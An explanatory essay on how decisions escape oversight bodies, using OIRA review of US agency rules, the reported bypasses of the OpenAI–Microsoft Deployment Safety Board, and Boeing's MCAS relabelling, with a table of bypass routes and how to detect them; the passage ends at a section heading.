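# How decisions are routed around oversight bodies, and how to detect and prevent it

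## What an oversight body's remit is, and what counts as bypassing it

An oversight body is a committee, board or office whose task is to review or approve decisions that other people make. Examples include a company's board of directors, a government office that checks draft regulations before ministries issue them, and the bodies at some AI developers that review a new model before its release. Their shared weakness is that they can review only what reaches them, and the people who bring matters to them are often the same people whose decisions they check. A decision that belonged on the agenda may never get there because nobody sent the committee the relevant contract, or because another department made the decision under another name. It may also arrive only after the company has committed itself.

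Organisations or states can also set up an oversight body together. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before deployment. When a group of European Union countries created a common patent, they gave the paperwork to the European Patent Office and had to set up a "select committee" of their own representatives to supervise it, with the European Commission as an observer. The EU's Court of Justice (2015) described this arrangement in its ruling on Spain's challenge to the scheme.

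### The parts of a remit

A body's *remit* is the set of matters that its founding text allows or requires it to review. That text may be a statute, a company charter, a contract or a board resolution. It must specify what subjects the body deals with, what event obliges someone to bring a matter to it (the *trigger*), what the body can then do, what it is entitled to see, and who resolves disputes about whether a matter falls within the remit.

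President Clinton's *Executive Order #12866* (1993) contains all of these parts. It governs the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews US federal agencies' draft regulations. A later order has amended it, according to the title of The Regulatory Group's *EO12866 amended by EO14215*, so this section uses the 1993 text as an example, not as current law.

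OIRA's remit covers agency rules of general application that the agency intends to have the force of law. Rules on military and foreign affairs mostly fall outside it, as do internal personnel matters and the rules of independent agencies. OIRA reviews a rule within this remit if it is "significant", meaning that it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, clash with another agency's plans, alter the budgetary impact of benefit programmes, or raise novel legal or policy issues. *Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA* (Mendelson and Wiener, 2014) cites Cass Sunstein, a former head of the office, for the figure that over 80% of the rules OIRA reviewed were not economically significant. Those rules were subject to review only on the other three grounds.

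Oversight bodies differ in how much power they have. An advisory body gives an opinion, which the manager may ignore. If a body's approval is required, nothing may happen until it agrees. If a body has a veto, the decision goes ahead unless it objects. This difference affects how easy it is to find missed reviews. A required approval that was never given will be missing from the file, but a decision that nobody reported to a body with a veto looks just like one that the body let pass. OIRA's power lies somewhere between approval and veto. An agency may not publish a significant rule until OIRA has finished or waived its review, but it may publish if the time limit (ordinarily 90 days) runs out and OIRA has not sent the rule back. The President or Vice President settles disputes that the head of OIRA cannot.

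The agency must give OIRA the draft rule, an explanation of why it is needed, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For the largest rules, it must also provide the underlying analysis and a comparison with the alternatives. If it is unclear whether an action falls within the scope of review, OIRA decides. Each agency sends OIRA a list of its planned actions and marks those it considers significant, and OIRA then has ten working days to overrule the agency on any of the others. This provision is strong, but OIRA's reliance on a list written by the agency is a weakness.

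### When a decision counts as a bypass

A *bypass* is a decision of the kind an oversight body exists to review that takes effect without its review, or reaches it too late for review to change the decision. This is true whatever the motive. Because the definition depends on the body's purpose, a decision can be a bypass even if nobody broke the letter of the remit. *Evasion* is a bypass that someone chose in order to avoid review. The *route* is the channel by which the decision left the body's agenda. One of many routes is the *side agreement*, a contract or understanding, separate from the main arrangement, that settles or limits a matter that belonged to the body.

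Lawful delegation is different from bypassing. If a committee, or the text that founded it, has assigned a class of small decisions to a manager, the manager who makes them is using a power that was knowingly given. Delegation can still be improper, which was one of the issues in the patent case. Spain argued that the EU legislature had improperly delegated the power to set patent fees, along with various administrative tasks. The Court of Justice restated a limit from its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, that an EU institution may not give a private entity discretion so wide that its use could amount to making economic policy. But it found that the legislature had delegated none of the implementing powers that belonged exclusively to the EU. The states had acted in their own capacity, as parties to the European Patent Convention. An auditor inside a company can likewise ask whose power was used and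 how much discretion came with it. A committee that lets a manager approve routine software updates has delegated those approvals, but it has delegated nothing to a manager who decides alone, with no such permission, that a major update is "routine".

A real emergency may justify acting before review. Under *Executive Order #12866*, an agency in an emergency must notify OIRA as soon as possible and supply the usual documents as far as practicable, so OIRA can still review the matter. Deadlines set by a statute or a court are predictable, so the agency must, as far as practicable, schedule its work to leave OIRA time for review. A team that acts first and tells nobody afterwards has bypassed oversight, even if the emergency was real.

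A remit can also have unintended gaps. If the people who wrote it did not foresee a product that came years later, a decision about that product can fall outside its wording even though it is exactly the sort of decision they worried about. This is a bypass because the decision escapes review, but nobody has evaded the oversight body, and the remedy is to amend the remit. The case is harder to judge once a manager has noticed the gap, because any later use of it is deliberate.

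### The right to decide and control over the decision

An oversight body can hold every power described above and still control very little. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They argued that real authority depends on who has the information.

Their model has a superior (say, a board) and a subordinate (say, management) who must choose among projects. Neither knows at the outset what each project is worth. By making an effort, the board learns this with probability *E* and management with probability *e*. An informed board picks the project it likes best, which is worth *B* to it. If only management is informed, management proposes its own favourite, and that project is worth on average α*B* to the board, where α is a number between 0 and 1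 that measures how well the two sides' interests agree. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. The board can therefore expect

*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · α*B* − the cost of the board's own effort.

The middle term represents rubber-stamping. An uninformed board approves management's proposal because the proposal is, on average, better for the board than doing nothing, and because choosing for itself without information might be worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the board is informed 10% of the time and management 80% of the time. The board has the final say on all 100 of every 100 decisions, but it imposes its own choice in only 10, approves management's choice in 72, and in 18 nothing happens.

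Aghion and Tirole describe an exception to the rubber stamp in a footnote. If some of the possible projects would harm the board, and management can prove which ones, then even an uninformed board can refuse to approve anything until management produces the proof. A veto can therefore force management to disclose information, but only when a proposal reaches the board. A committee that has never heard of a contract cannot demand an explanation before consenting to it, which is why a bypass does more damage than a badly informed review.

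The board's position is worse when its subordinates' aims differ a lot from its own, because they have reason to withhold what they know from a board that may overrule them. Urgency also weakens the board, since with less time it investigates less thoroughly and is more likely to rubber-stamp decisions. Overload has the same effect. Mendelson and Wiener report that OIRA's staff fell from over 80 in the 1980s to under 50 while the range of matters it reviewed was growing. According to Aghion and Tirole, sharing authority in a joint body could either strengthen or weaken oversight. Partners with different aims may each investigate harder and object more often, or the subordinate may play one off against the other.

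The same model supports an argument against oversight. Managers who expect the board to overrule them put less work into finding good projects, so closer scrutiny reduces initiative. But Aghion and Tirole contrast their case with embezzlement and tax cheating, where both sides know in advance which action is wrong and more checking simply improves behaviour. A safety committee's work includes both kinds of case. The concern about initiative is reasonable when the committee judges whether a model is safe enough, which is an open question, but it is a very weak objection to a plain duty to bring every release to the committee.

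### Why managers avoid review in good faith

Most of the reasons Mendelson and Wiener give for US agencies avoiding OIRA are ones a conscientious official could hold. Review takes time, and sometimes it ends with the agency withdrawing the rule. Over 90% of economically significant rules, and over 70% of all rules, also changed during OIRA review, apparently because of it, though agencies and OIRA disclose too little for anyone to be certain. Agency staff often believe they understand the technical questions, the statute and the public's comments better than the reviewer does, and an objection is especially hard to accept when it comes after several years' work.

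A manager who bypasses an oversight body may be right about the subject, but has still taken the decision away from the people whose job was to check it. Lisa Heinzerling, a former senior official at the Environmental Protection Agency, has argued that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) blocked important rules without adequate justification, while Cass Sunstein maintains that its review generally improved them. An outsider can recognise a bypass of OIRA without settling that disagreement.

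Agencies also have reasons to cooperate. A reviewer can improve a proposal or become its ally, and an agency that avoids OIRA this year has to deal with it again next year. How often agencies avoid review is unclear. Alex Acs and Charles Cameron, whose work Mendelson and Wiener discuss, looked at 25 federal agencies and found no sign that they were splitting large rules into smaller ones to stay under the threshold, but they acknowledge that their measure was coarse and could easily miss a few important cases. All of this evidence concerns American agencies. We can only infer that managers at an AI company feel the same temptation to avoid review, but the inference is modest because impatience with delay and confidence in one's own expertise are hardly unique to government.

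### An invented example

Suppose an AI developer has a safety committee whose charter defines its remit in one sentence: "The committee approves model releases." In March, management signs a contract giving a large software firm early access to a model that the developer plans to release in September. From April, the firm may try the model out on 2,000 of its own customers. The sales department handles the contract, and nobody there thinks of it as a release. The committee hears about it in June.

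Whether a decision bypassed the committee depends on whether it was the kind of matter the committee exists to review, whether it took effect before the committee had reviewed it, and why management chose that route.

Whether the contract counts as a "release" is better judged by the committee's purpose than by the dictionary. If the developer set up the committee to consider what outsiders might do with a model before they can use it, the contract falls within its remit, because the 2,000 customers are outsiders. The answer would be less clear if the contract had gone to a testing firm with five people, who were to probe the model's safeguards on the developer's own machines. Outsiders would still have had access, but for a purpose close to the committee's own, and reasonable people could disagree. Someone has to settle such doubts, and if the founding text doesn't specify who, management's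 reading wins by default because management acts first.

The contract took effect, in the sense that matters, when management signed it in March, rather than when the first customer used the model in April or when the committee found out in June. Suppose cancelling the contract would cost $20 million, and the committee puts the net harm of letting it run at $15 million. The committee would have refused the contract in February, but in June it lets it run because cancelling would cost more than it saves. Aghion and Tirole describe the same structure, in which a subordinate may start without permission and the superior can stop the work later only at a cost, so the superior steps in only when the loss is large. If a clause had made the contract conditional on the committee's approval, it would not have taken effect at signing.

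Those facts establish a bypass. Whether it was also evasion depends on why management used a partner contract, which the committee can't tell from the contract alone. The sales department may have used the same form since before the committee existed, or the partner may have set a deadline. Mendelson and Wiener warn against inferring motive from the route. An agency that issues informal guidance instead of a rule may be trying to stay out of court and have no objection to OIRA review. The EU Court of Justice also requires objective, relevant and consistent evidence of motive before it strikes down a measure on the ground that an institution adopted it "with the aim of evading a procedure" that the treaty prescribes. Spain lost on this point because it presented no such evidence. The test binds EU institutions, not companies, but the burden of proof seems about right for a committee considering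 whether to accuse its own management. In the example, the evidence might be a draft in which "release" became "preview" the day after someone asked whether the committee had to approve. If the committee finds no such evidence, it should treat the contract as a bypass without evasion and rewrite the one sentence that allowed it.

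## How decisions missed the OpenAI and Microsoft safety board

The invented contract has real counterparts at OpenAI. Former directors, executives and employees have described three occasions when a decision about GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, or a later version of it missed the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) or nearly did. Much of the evidence became public in 2026, first in a magazine investigation and then at a trial in Oakland, California, in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk was suing the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft. Most of it is testimony or press reporting, so it matters who made each claim and whether they made it under oath.

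The DSB was separate from OpenAI's ordinary board of directors. The ordinary board could hire and fire Altman, and it relied on him for much of what it knew about the DSB. Below, "the directors" means the members of the ordinary board.

### What the DSB had to review

Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a paper for the British government, gives the fullest description of the DSB. It dates the board's processes to 2021, before any law or outside commitment called for them. Microsoft and OpenAI had together defined capability thresholds, or levels of ability in a model, that triggered a review before the model's "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment is the use of a model inside another product, such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

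Staff at the two companies prepared the documents for each review. According to Microsoft, these recorded how the companies had identified, measured and managed a model's risks, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and, where appropriate, third-party evaluations. The review also covered work to discover what the model could do. The DSB had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviewed the model's safety as part of a finished product, with the product's extra safeguards in place.

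Microsoft's description of the DSB omits much that an auditor would want to know, including the members' names, the number of seats each company held, the voting rule and the thresholds themselves. Microsoft also didn't specify who decided whether a model had reached a threshold, or what happened if one company wanted to go ahead and the other did not. Journalists and witnesses refer to the DSB's "approval" and "clearance", which suggests that a model needed its consent, but Microsoft wrote only of "review". The paper dates from 2023, after at least two of the three episodes, and Microsoft expected the process to keep changing, so the rule in force in 2022 may have been worded differently.

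The DSB is a different body from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which now oversees major releases and which OpenAI (2025) dates to May 2024.

### Three features, one approval

In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board (DSB) had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one, reportedly after she asked for the papers. The numbers come from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt from a book by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders' accounts. This is second-hand press reporting, and none of it is sworn testimony.

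If the account is right, the directors received a false report of approval. The summary doesn't indicate whether OpenAI had switched on the two unapproved features, or was about to, so we can't tell from it whether the features bypassed the DSB. But the false report would have weakened the directors' own oversight, because they were not going to test GPT-4 themselves, and a director who hears that the specialists have approved a feature has little reason to ask more about it.

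A board that believes a false report thinks the checking is finished. This is worse than the rubber-stamping in Aghion and Tirole's model, where an uninformed board knows that it is uninformed.

Such a report could be an innocent mistake. The DSB might have discussed all three features and approved one outright and the others with conditions, and "approved" might have been a careless summary. Altman might also have repeated what someone told him. Only the DSB's dated record of its decisions could separate these possibilities from a deliberate falsehood.

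The record would also have made the error easy to find. Because two of the three features were unapproved, a director who asked for the paperwork on one chosen at random would have had a two-in-three chance of finding the error, and asking for the paperwork on any two would have been certain to reveal it.

Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board of directors "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. Her testimony was sworn, but she has close ties to Musk, the plaintiff. She works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Her complaint was about communication with the directors, and it doesn't establish whether the DSB had reviewed ChatGPT.

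### Microsoft's test in India

Signs of the second episode were public long before anyone connected it with the DSB. In *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, Al-Sibai reported evidence that Microsoft had tested its Bing chatbot on users in India at the end of 2022, months before the Western launch. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had pointed out this evidence.

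The claim about missing approval reached a wide audience in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their finding that Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022, without clearance from the DSB and on people who did not know they were using it. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The *New Yorker* article is press reporting based on more than 100 interviews and some internal documents.

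Tasha McCauley, another director, found out by chance when an employee took her aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, according to a passage of the investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

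Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told *The New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had, as Madhyamam reports. The use of GPT-4 is the firmest fact in the episode, because Microsoft had no obvious reason to admit it falsely. The admission doesn't establish that the company needed the DSB's approval or went ahead without it, and those points still rest on the reporting.

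It is also unclear what Altman knew and when. Madhyamam writes both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both can be true if the advice came from staff lower down. In that case Altman may have learned of the test late, and how long he stayed silent depends on when he found out. If he already knew when he briefed the directors, he left out something they would obviously have wanted to hear. The quoted passage describes him as neglecting to mention the test, which fits better with his already knowing but doesn't prove it.

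The decision missed the board because one partner acted alone. OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to review models together, but Microsoft ran the search engine and evidently had a working copy of the model, so it could start a test without any action by OpenAI. OpenAI could object, and reportedly did. But it may not have been able to press the objection, because Microsoft supplied the computing power OpenAI used to train its models and, according to the investigation, also had a contractual power to block OpenAI's mergers. A joint board like this controls a partner only as far as the partner chooses to comply, unless someone else can switch off the partner's access to the model.

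On the 2023 wording, the test appears to have been the DSB's business, because Bing was a downstream product, its users were members of the public, and GPT-4 was a model the DSB did review. A defender of Microsoft could answer that a limited trial is not a deployment. The company's 2023 paper lists an "incremental release strategy" among the steps it took to manage Bing Chat's risks, because a small release brings problems to light before a large one. That is sensible engineering, and a product team could have seen the Indian test as caution. It is still a poor reason to skip the DSB, because people in a small trial are exposed to the model just as fully as people in a large one. Somebody at Microsoft may also have believed that the company's own product review was enough. No public evidence establishes Microsoft's motive, so this is a probable bypass, with evasion unproven.

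Opinions differ on how much harm it did. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, thought the model in India posed no great risk but that the precedent mattered. thezvi claims lasting damage because the test put "Sydney", the name attached to the early Bing chatbot's erratic persona, into later models' training data. He offers no evidence for this in his discussion of the episode, and later public use of Bing would have put the name there anyway. Campbell's position is more useful for a committee. If staff learn that they can skip the review when a model seems harmless, whether a review happens will depend on their own guess about the danger, which is the judgement the DSB existed to check.

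### The model that supposedly needed no review

The third episode has the best evidence because the main witness testified under oath. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer and left to co-found a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab. In a video deposition played in court in May 2026, she described a conversation with Altman about whether a new model had to go to the DSB.

Reports differ slightly on what Altman told Murati. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reports that he said the legal department had determined that the model did not need to go through the DSB. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that he said the legal team had cleared the model to bypass the board. In the first account, the lawyers interpreted the DSB's remit as excluding the model. The second is closer to a waiver, which would exempt a model that the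 remit did cover. Lawyers are well placed to interpret a remit, but they need authorization from somebody to waive it.

Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. She testified that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". Asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". She said that after checking with Kwon, she sent the model to the DSB.

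Her testimony is strong evidence that the two men gave her different accounts, but weaker evidence that Altman lied, since he could have misunderstood his lawyers or heard "probably not" as "no". Her answer about his truthfulness was an opinion, though an informed one, because she had worked closely with him. She also complained that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times. Murati now runs a competitor, which is a reason for some caution, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify removing him.

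Other witnesses identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, and the accounts conflict here. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial daily, reported that Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as one of a series of facts he expected to prove. Schizer was an expert witness on nonprofit governance, asked to give his opinion assuming those facts were true, and he had no firsthand knowledge of the release. He had charged Musk's side $1,500 an hour and estimated his total so far at $300,000 to $375,000.

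Murati's and Molo's accounts agree on the false statement but differ on what followed. If Murati sent the model to the DSB and the DSB finished its review before the release, the attempted bypass failed. If OpenAI released the model first, the bypass succeeded, and a later review would not undo it. Both accounts could be right if the model went to the DSB but was released before the review was finished, or if they refer to different versions. Checking this would require the dates of the DSB's decision and the release. Without those dates, Murati's account deserves more weight on whether the model reached the DSB, because she was there and testified to it, while Molo was a lawyer putting an assumption to an expert.

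Claiming that a matter is out of scope is an effective way around an oversight body because it works before the body knows there is anything to discuss. If Murati had accepted Altman's answer, the DSB would have had no rejected application on file and no reason to complain. Such a claim is also hard to challenge, because an engineer who might argue with a chief executive about safety is much less likely to argue with what sounds like settled legal advice. In this case, Murati checked the claim by asking the person whose opinion Altman was supposedly passing on.

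Someone might reasonably have argued that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the DSB's review, because the trigger depended on capability thresholds and a new version of a model the DSB had already reviewed crosses no new threshold. Altman and Kwon don't make this argument in any of the reports. Any such argument should have gone to the DSB, but nothing Microsoft published gives the DSB the power, which OIRA has, to settle such questions itself.

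In Schizer's opinion, on the assumed facts, directors cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. That seems right, but it does not establish what happened.

### The replies, and how the trial ended

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. He disputed the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Associated Press). Musk's lawyers cross-examined him using testimony from Murati, Toner and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. In both reports he answers only in general terms and does not give his own version of the three features, the Indian test or the conversation with Murati. His accusers' accounts of those details are therefore largely unanswered,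 but this gap in the evidence should not be treated as a confession.

OpenAI dismissed Musk's case as sour grapes from a competitor. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, reported that several OpenAI witnesses, including its "chief futurist", disputed that the company had abandoned its safety commitments. Their evidence is about the company's general conduct, and a company can take safety seriously even if one of its models misses a review.

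The former directors also spoke in general terms much of the time. Toner testified that they removed Altman in November 2023 over a "pattern of behavior" involving his candour and his resistance to board oversight, with "no one single cause". McCauley testified, according to Piedmont Exedra, that they seriously doubted whether they could trust what he told them. It would therefore be wrong to say that the directors fired Altman over the DSB, though the episodes may have contributed to their distrust. Farrow and Marantz found no "smoking gun" in the internal memos they read. They described an accumulation of alleged deceptions, each of which a reader might dismiss on its own.

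On 18 May, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advisory verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explained that the limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jury also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, and that the judge was expected to issue a written ruling.

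The verdict therefore contains no finding on any of the three episodes. It neither clears Altman or Microsoft of bypassing the DSB nor discredits Murati. Fortune (2026) quoted the judge as seeing "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", but she meant the finding that Musk had missed the deadline.

A verdict on the merits might not have helped much either. Musk claimed that OpenAI and its founders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. A jury could have decided those claims for either side without determining whether GPT-4 Turbo went to the DSB.

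OpenAI had an earlier opportunity to establish the facts itself, when new directors oversaw an investigation into the events around Altman's removal after his return in 2023. thezvi, drawing on the *New Yorker* article, writes that the investigation focused on narrow questions of possible criminality and ended without a published report. Altman told the magazine he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on it. A person with direct knowledge of the situation called this "an absolute, outright lie".

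Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested* described the case as heading to appeal. Musk would first have to challenge the jury's finding on when his time to sue ran out. The judge suggested that he would struggle to do so because that was a question of fact.

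## Listing the routes by which a decision can avoid review

The episodes at OpenAI and Microsoft show only a few of the routes around an oversight body. Scholars have described many more by studying US government agencies, which have dealt with one central reviewer, the White House office OIRA, since 1981.

In *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* (2013), Jennifer Nou, a former adviser at the office, argued that an agency can protect a decision by making it harder to review. The President's staff have limited time, so they will reverse fewer decisions if each review takes longer. Mendelson and Wiener extended her list to twelve tactics, adding court settlements, enforcement cases and reliance on other people's standards. They describe what agencies could do, not how often they do it. Most of the answers in the table are theirs, but several of the signs are inferences from how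 the route works.

| Route | Sign that gives it away | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a rule or understating its effect | Related items arrive close together, each just under the threshold; "minor" items later turn out large | Count related items as one; call in smaller items; compare old estimates with results |
| Guidance documents | People treat a "non-binding" document as binding | Review by effect; ask for a list of planned guidance |
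| Letters, speeches, press releases | Outsiders change their behaviour after an announcement | Ask to see important statements in advance |
| Court settlements | A lawsuit concerns a subject in the remit | See the terms before anyone signs |
| Enforcement cases | Similar cases against a whole industry | Review the policy behind the series |
| Case-by-case decisions | A run of permits or refusals that all go the same way | Review the pattern, and leave the single case alone |
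| Private or international standards | The agency adopts an outside text unchanged | Take part while the outside body is drafting |
| Leaving the matter to another government | The agency declines to act and points to someone else | Review refusals to act; take complaints from outsiders |
| Bunching, or submitting just before a deadline | A pile of submissions, or one with days to spare | Require early notice; make the agency rank its items |
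| Obscure analysis | Unclear estimates, or alternatives nobody would choose | Get a second reader; assume the worse figure until the agency explains |
| Building a coalition | Allies commit themselves publicly before the review | Join the discussion earlier; find outside advisers |
| Independence from the reviewer | Work moves to a body that the remit omits | Extend the remit to follow the work |

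### Splitting a matter or understating it

An agency can keep a rule that would cost the economy $190 million a year below OIRA's $100 million threshold by issuing it as two rules of $95 million each. According to Mendelson and Wiener, who rely on Nou's research, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agreed for a time to submit its rules with an effect above $25 million to OIRA, partly to deter splitting. With a $25 million threshold, the agency in the example would need at least eight rules instead of two, each with its own draft and round of public comment.

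The agreement went further than the executive order that set OIRA's remit. It also discouraged other agencies from splitting, since they could see that it might lead to closer review of everything they did. An overseer with a good working relationship, or enough leverage, can therefore sometimes tighten a threshold without a change to its founding text.

Splitting a rule has drawbacks for the agency even if nobody notices. A rule often reflects a political bargain in which each side accepts a part it dislikes to get a part it wants, and splitting the rule can undo that bargain. Opponents also find it easier to attack the pieces one at a time. Some rules, such as a national air-quality standard, are hard to divide. A piece that falls under the financial threshold may still qualify for review on other grounds.

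Understating a rule's cost is harder to catch because the reviewer has to check the estimate itself. One unreviewed rule that turns out to cost $150 million may be an honest forecasting error. If the same agency produces five such rules, OIRA has reason to look at how that agency forecasts costs.

Inflation also lowers the real value of a threshold set in dollars. President Reagan set the $100 million figure in 1981, and a rule with that effect in 2013 would have had an effect of only $39 million in 1981 dollars. OIRA's review therefore now covers rules with smaller real effects, without anyone having to decide that it should.

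### Relabelling: Boeing and MCAS

A matter can also escape close review when someone describes something new as part of something that already exists. Boeing staff discussed doing this in 2013, during the development of the 737 MAX airliner, and a written record of their reasoning survives.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was new software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Speed Trim was a flight-control system already on the 737. According to HeraldNet, Boeing warned in a document that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Staff were to always present it as an addition to Speed Trim. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Boeing Records (Second Set)* includes a two-page item from May and June 2013 titled "MCAS/Speed Trim", which the committee describes in its index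 as a plan to avoid emphasising MCAS as new.

The label mattered because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's employees carry out some certification tasks on its behalf. The FAA intended this for well-understood or low-risk designs, so that its own staff could stay directly involved in anything safety-critical or "new and novel". An addition to an existing system sounds well understood or low-risk. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 (32%) and 79 of 91 by November 2016 (87%).

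The delegated employees were poorly placed to correct a misleading label. In several cases they did not pass important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of them reported experiencing "undue pressure".

Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid the word "new". Airlines wanted pilots to move from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training, as committee members noted in HeraldNet's *Panel reveals Boeing memos, calls on Muilenburg to resign*. The House report, as quoted in Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*, concluded that Boeing played down the fact that MCAS was a new system to avoid greater FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. It also found that Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical.

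Boeing's defenders could point out that the label had some basis. The committee's index lists a 2015 presentation about the interaction between MCAS and Speed Trim, so engineers had some reason to think of the two together. It also lists a July 2014 presentation that described MCAS to Southwest Airlines, so Boeing was not hiding the system from everyone. The 2013 document also doesn't show that the FAA would have examined MCAS properly if Boeing had called it new.

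But according to the document, the label was chosen for its effect on certification and training, when accuracy would have been a much better reason. This is unusually good evidence of evasion, at least by the people in that discussion, and most committees will never find a document like it.

The label also stayed in use after the design it described had changed. Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016, and a company engineer later acknowledged that a late change had extended it to low-speed flight. On both flights that crashed, MCAS activated while the aircraft was within its normal range of flying conditions. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The committee's staff blamed a series of errors, including faulty technical assumptions and grossly insufficient FAA oversight, so the label alone does not explain the crashes.

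An overseer can look for relabelling by comparing how a company describes the same thing to its engineers, its customers and its reviewer. If the engineers hold meetings about a "function" that appears in the submission only as an "enhancement", somebody should explain the difference. It is better to base the depth of review on what a thing can do and what happens if it fails, rather than on whether it counts as new. The company will usually win arguments about newness because it knows more about the design. The reviewer should also reassess both the capabilities and the consequences of failure whenever the design changes.

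### Changing the instrument

An agency can try to change how people behave without issuing a rule. It can publish guidance on how it reads existing law, write a letter to one company and post it online, or announce a policy in a speech. Guidance isn't legally binding, and courts defer to it less than to a rule, but companies often follow it anyway to avoid trouble with the agency.

OIRA noticed this route early. In 2007 President George W. Bush ordered agencies to submit significant guidance for review. President Obama cancelled the order in 2009, but his budget office continued to claim the power to review such documents. The public records suggest that OIRA used this power sparingly. Mendelson and Wiener found no more than eight documents with "guidance" in the title in any year from 1998 to 2013, against hundreds of rulemaking documents. The records are incomplete, though. *The New York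 Times* reported in 2012 that OIRA was holding up an important piece of EPA guidance, which doesn't appear in them.

An agency can also submit guidance to the reviewer and still avoid part of the review. In 2011 the Department of Health and Human Services used a guidance document to address which medical services counted as "essential health benefits" under the Affordable Care Act. The department gave public notice, and OIRA cleared the document. But critics, including a group of senators, objected that the department had avoided the cost-benefit analysis it would have needed for a rule. A committee should therefore check both whether a submission arrived and which documents came with it.

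Less formal statements are easy to make and often easy to catch, but one that nobody objects to may last a long time. In 2000 the workplace safety agency posted a letter suggesting that its rules on office ergonomics covered people working from home. The letter caused an uproar, and the agency withdrew it within 48 hours.

Court settlements are more serious. Suppose a campaign group sues an agency for failing to regulate power plants. The agency settles, and a judge approves an agreement that commits the agency to issue a certain kind of rule by a set date. By the time the draft rule reaches OIRA, the agreement may have excluded the alternatives OIRA would have preferred. John Graham, a former head of OIRA, gave a real example in which the EPA committed itself to regulate power-plant emissions. A company can restrict its safety committee in the same way by signing a contract before the committee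 reviews the decision.

An agency can reach a settlement only if someone sues it and the two sides agree on terms. But the scholar Daniel Walters has suggested that dissatisfied officials sometimes invite the lawsuit.

Agencies can also make policy through enforcement. The EPA sued every maker of heavy-duty diesel engines and obtained major regulatory concessions from the industry in the settlements. Individual permits can have a similar effect. According to John Graham and Cory Liu, the EPA in effect set its mountaintop mining policy partly through permit decisions on 175 mine sites. Each decision alone would have looked too small and specific for OIRA, which had no history of reviewing individual cases.

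White House rules also limit what OIRA can examine. Staff may not contact an agency about a specific enforcement case or adjudication unless the White House Counsel's Office has cleared it. The rule is justified because a president who can intervene in individual cases can punish enemies and protect friends. An overseer can still follow it and ask for an annual account of how an agency has decided its cases, which would reveal a change of policy without giving the overseer influence over anyone's permit.

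These routes have drawbacks for the agency. An agency that makes policy through cases has to wait for a suitable case, and companies not involved in it may not realise that the outcome applies to them. A rule still works best if the agency wants everyone to change their behaviour by a set date.

### Acting through another body

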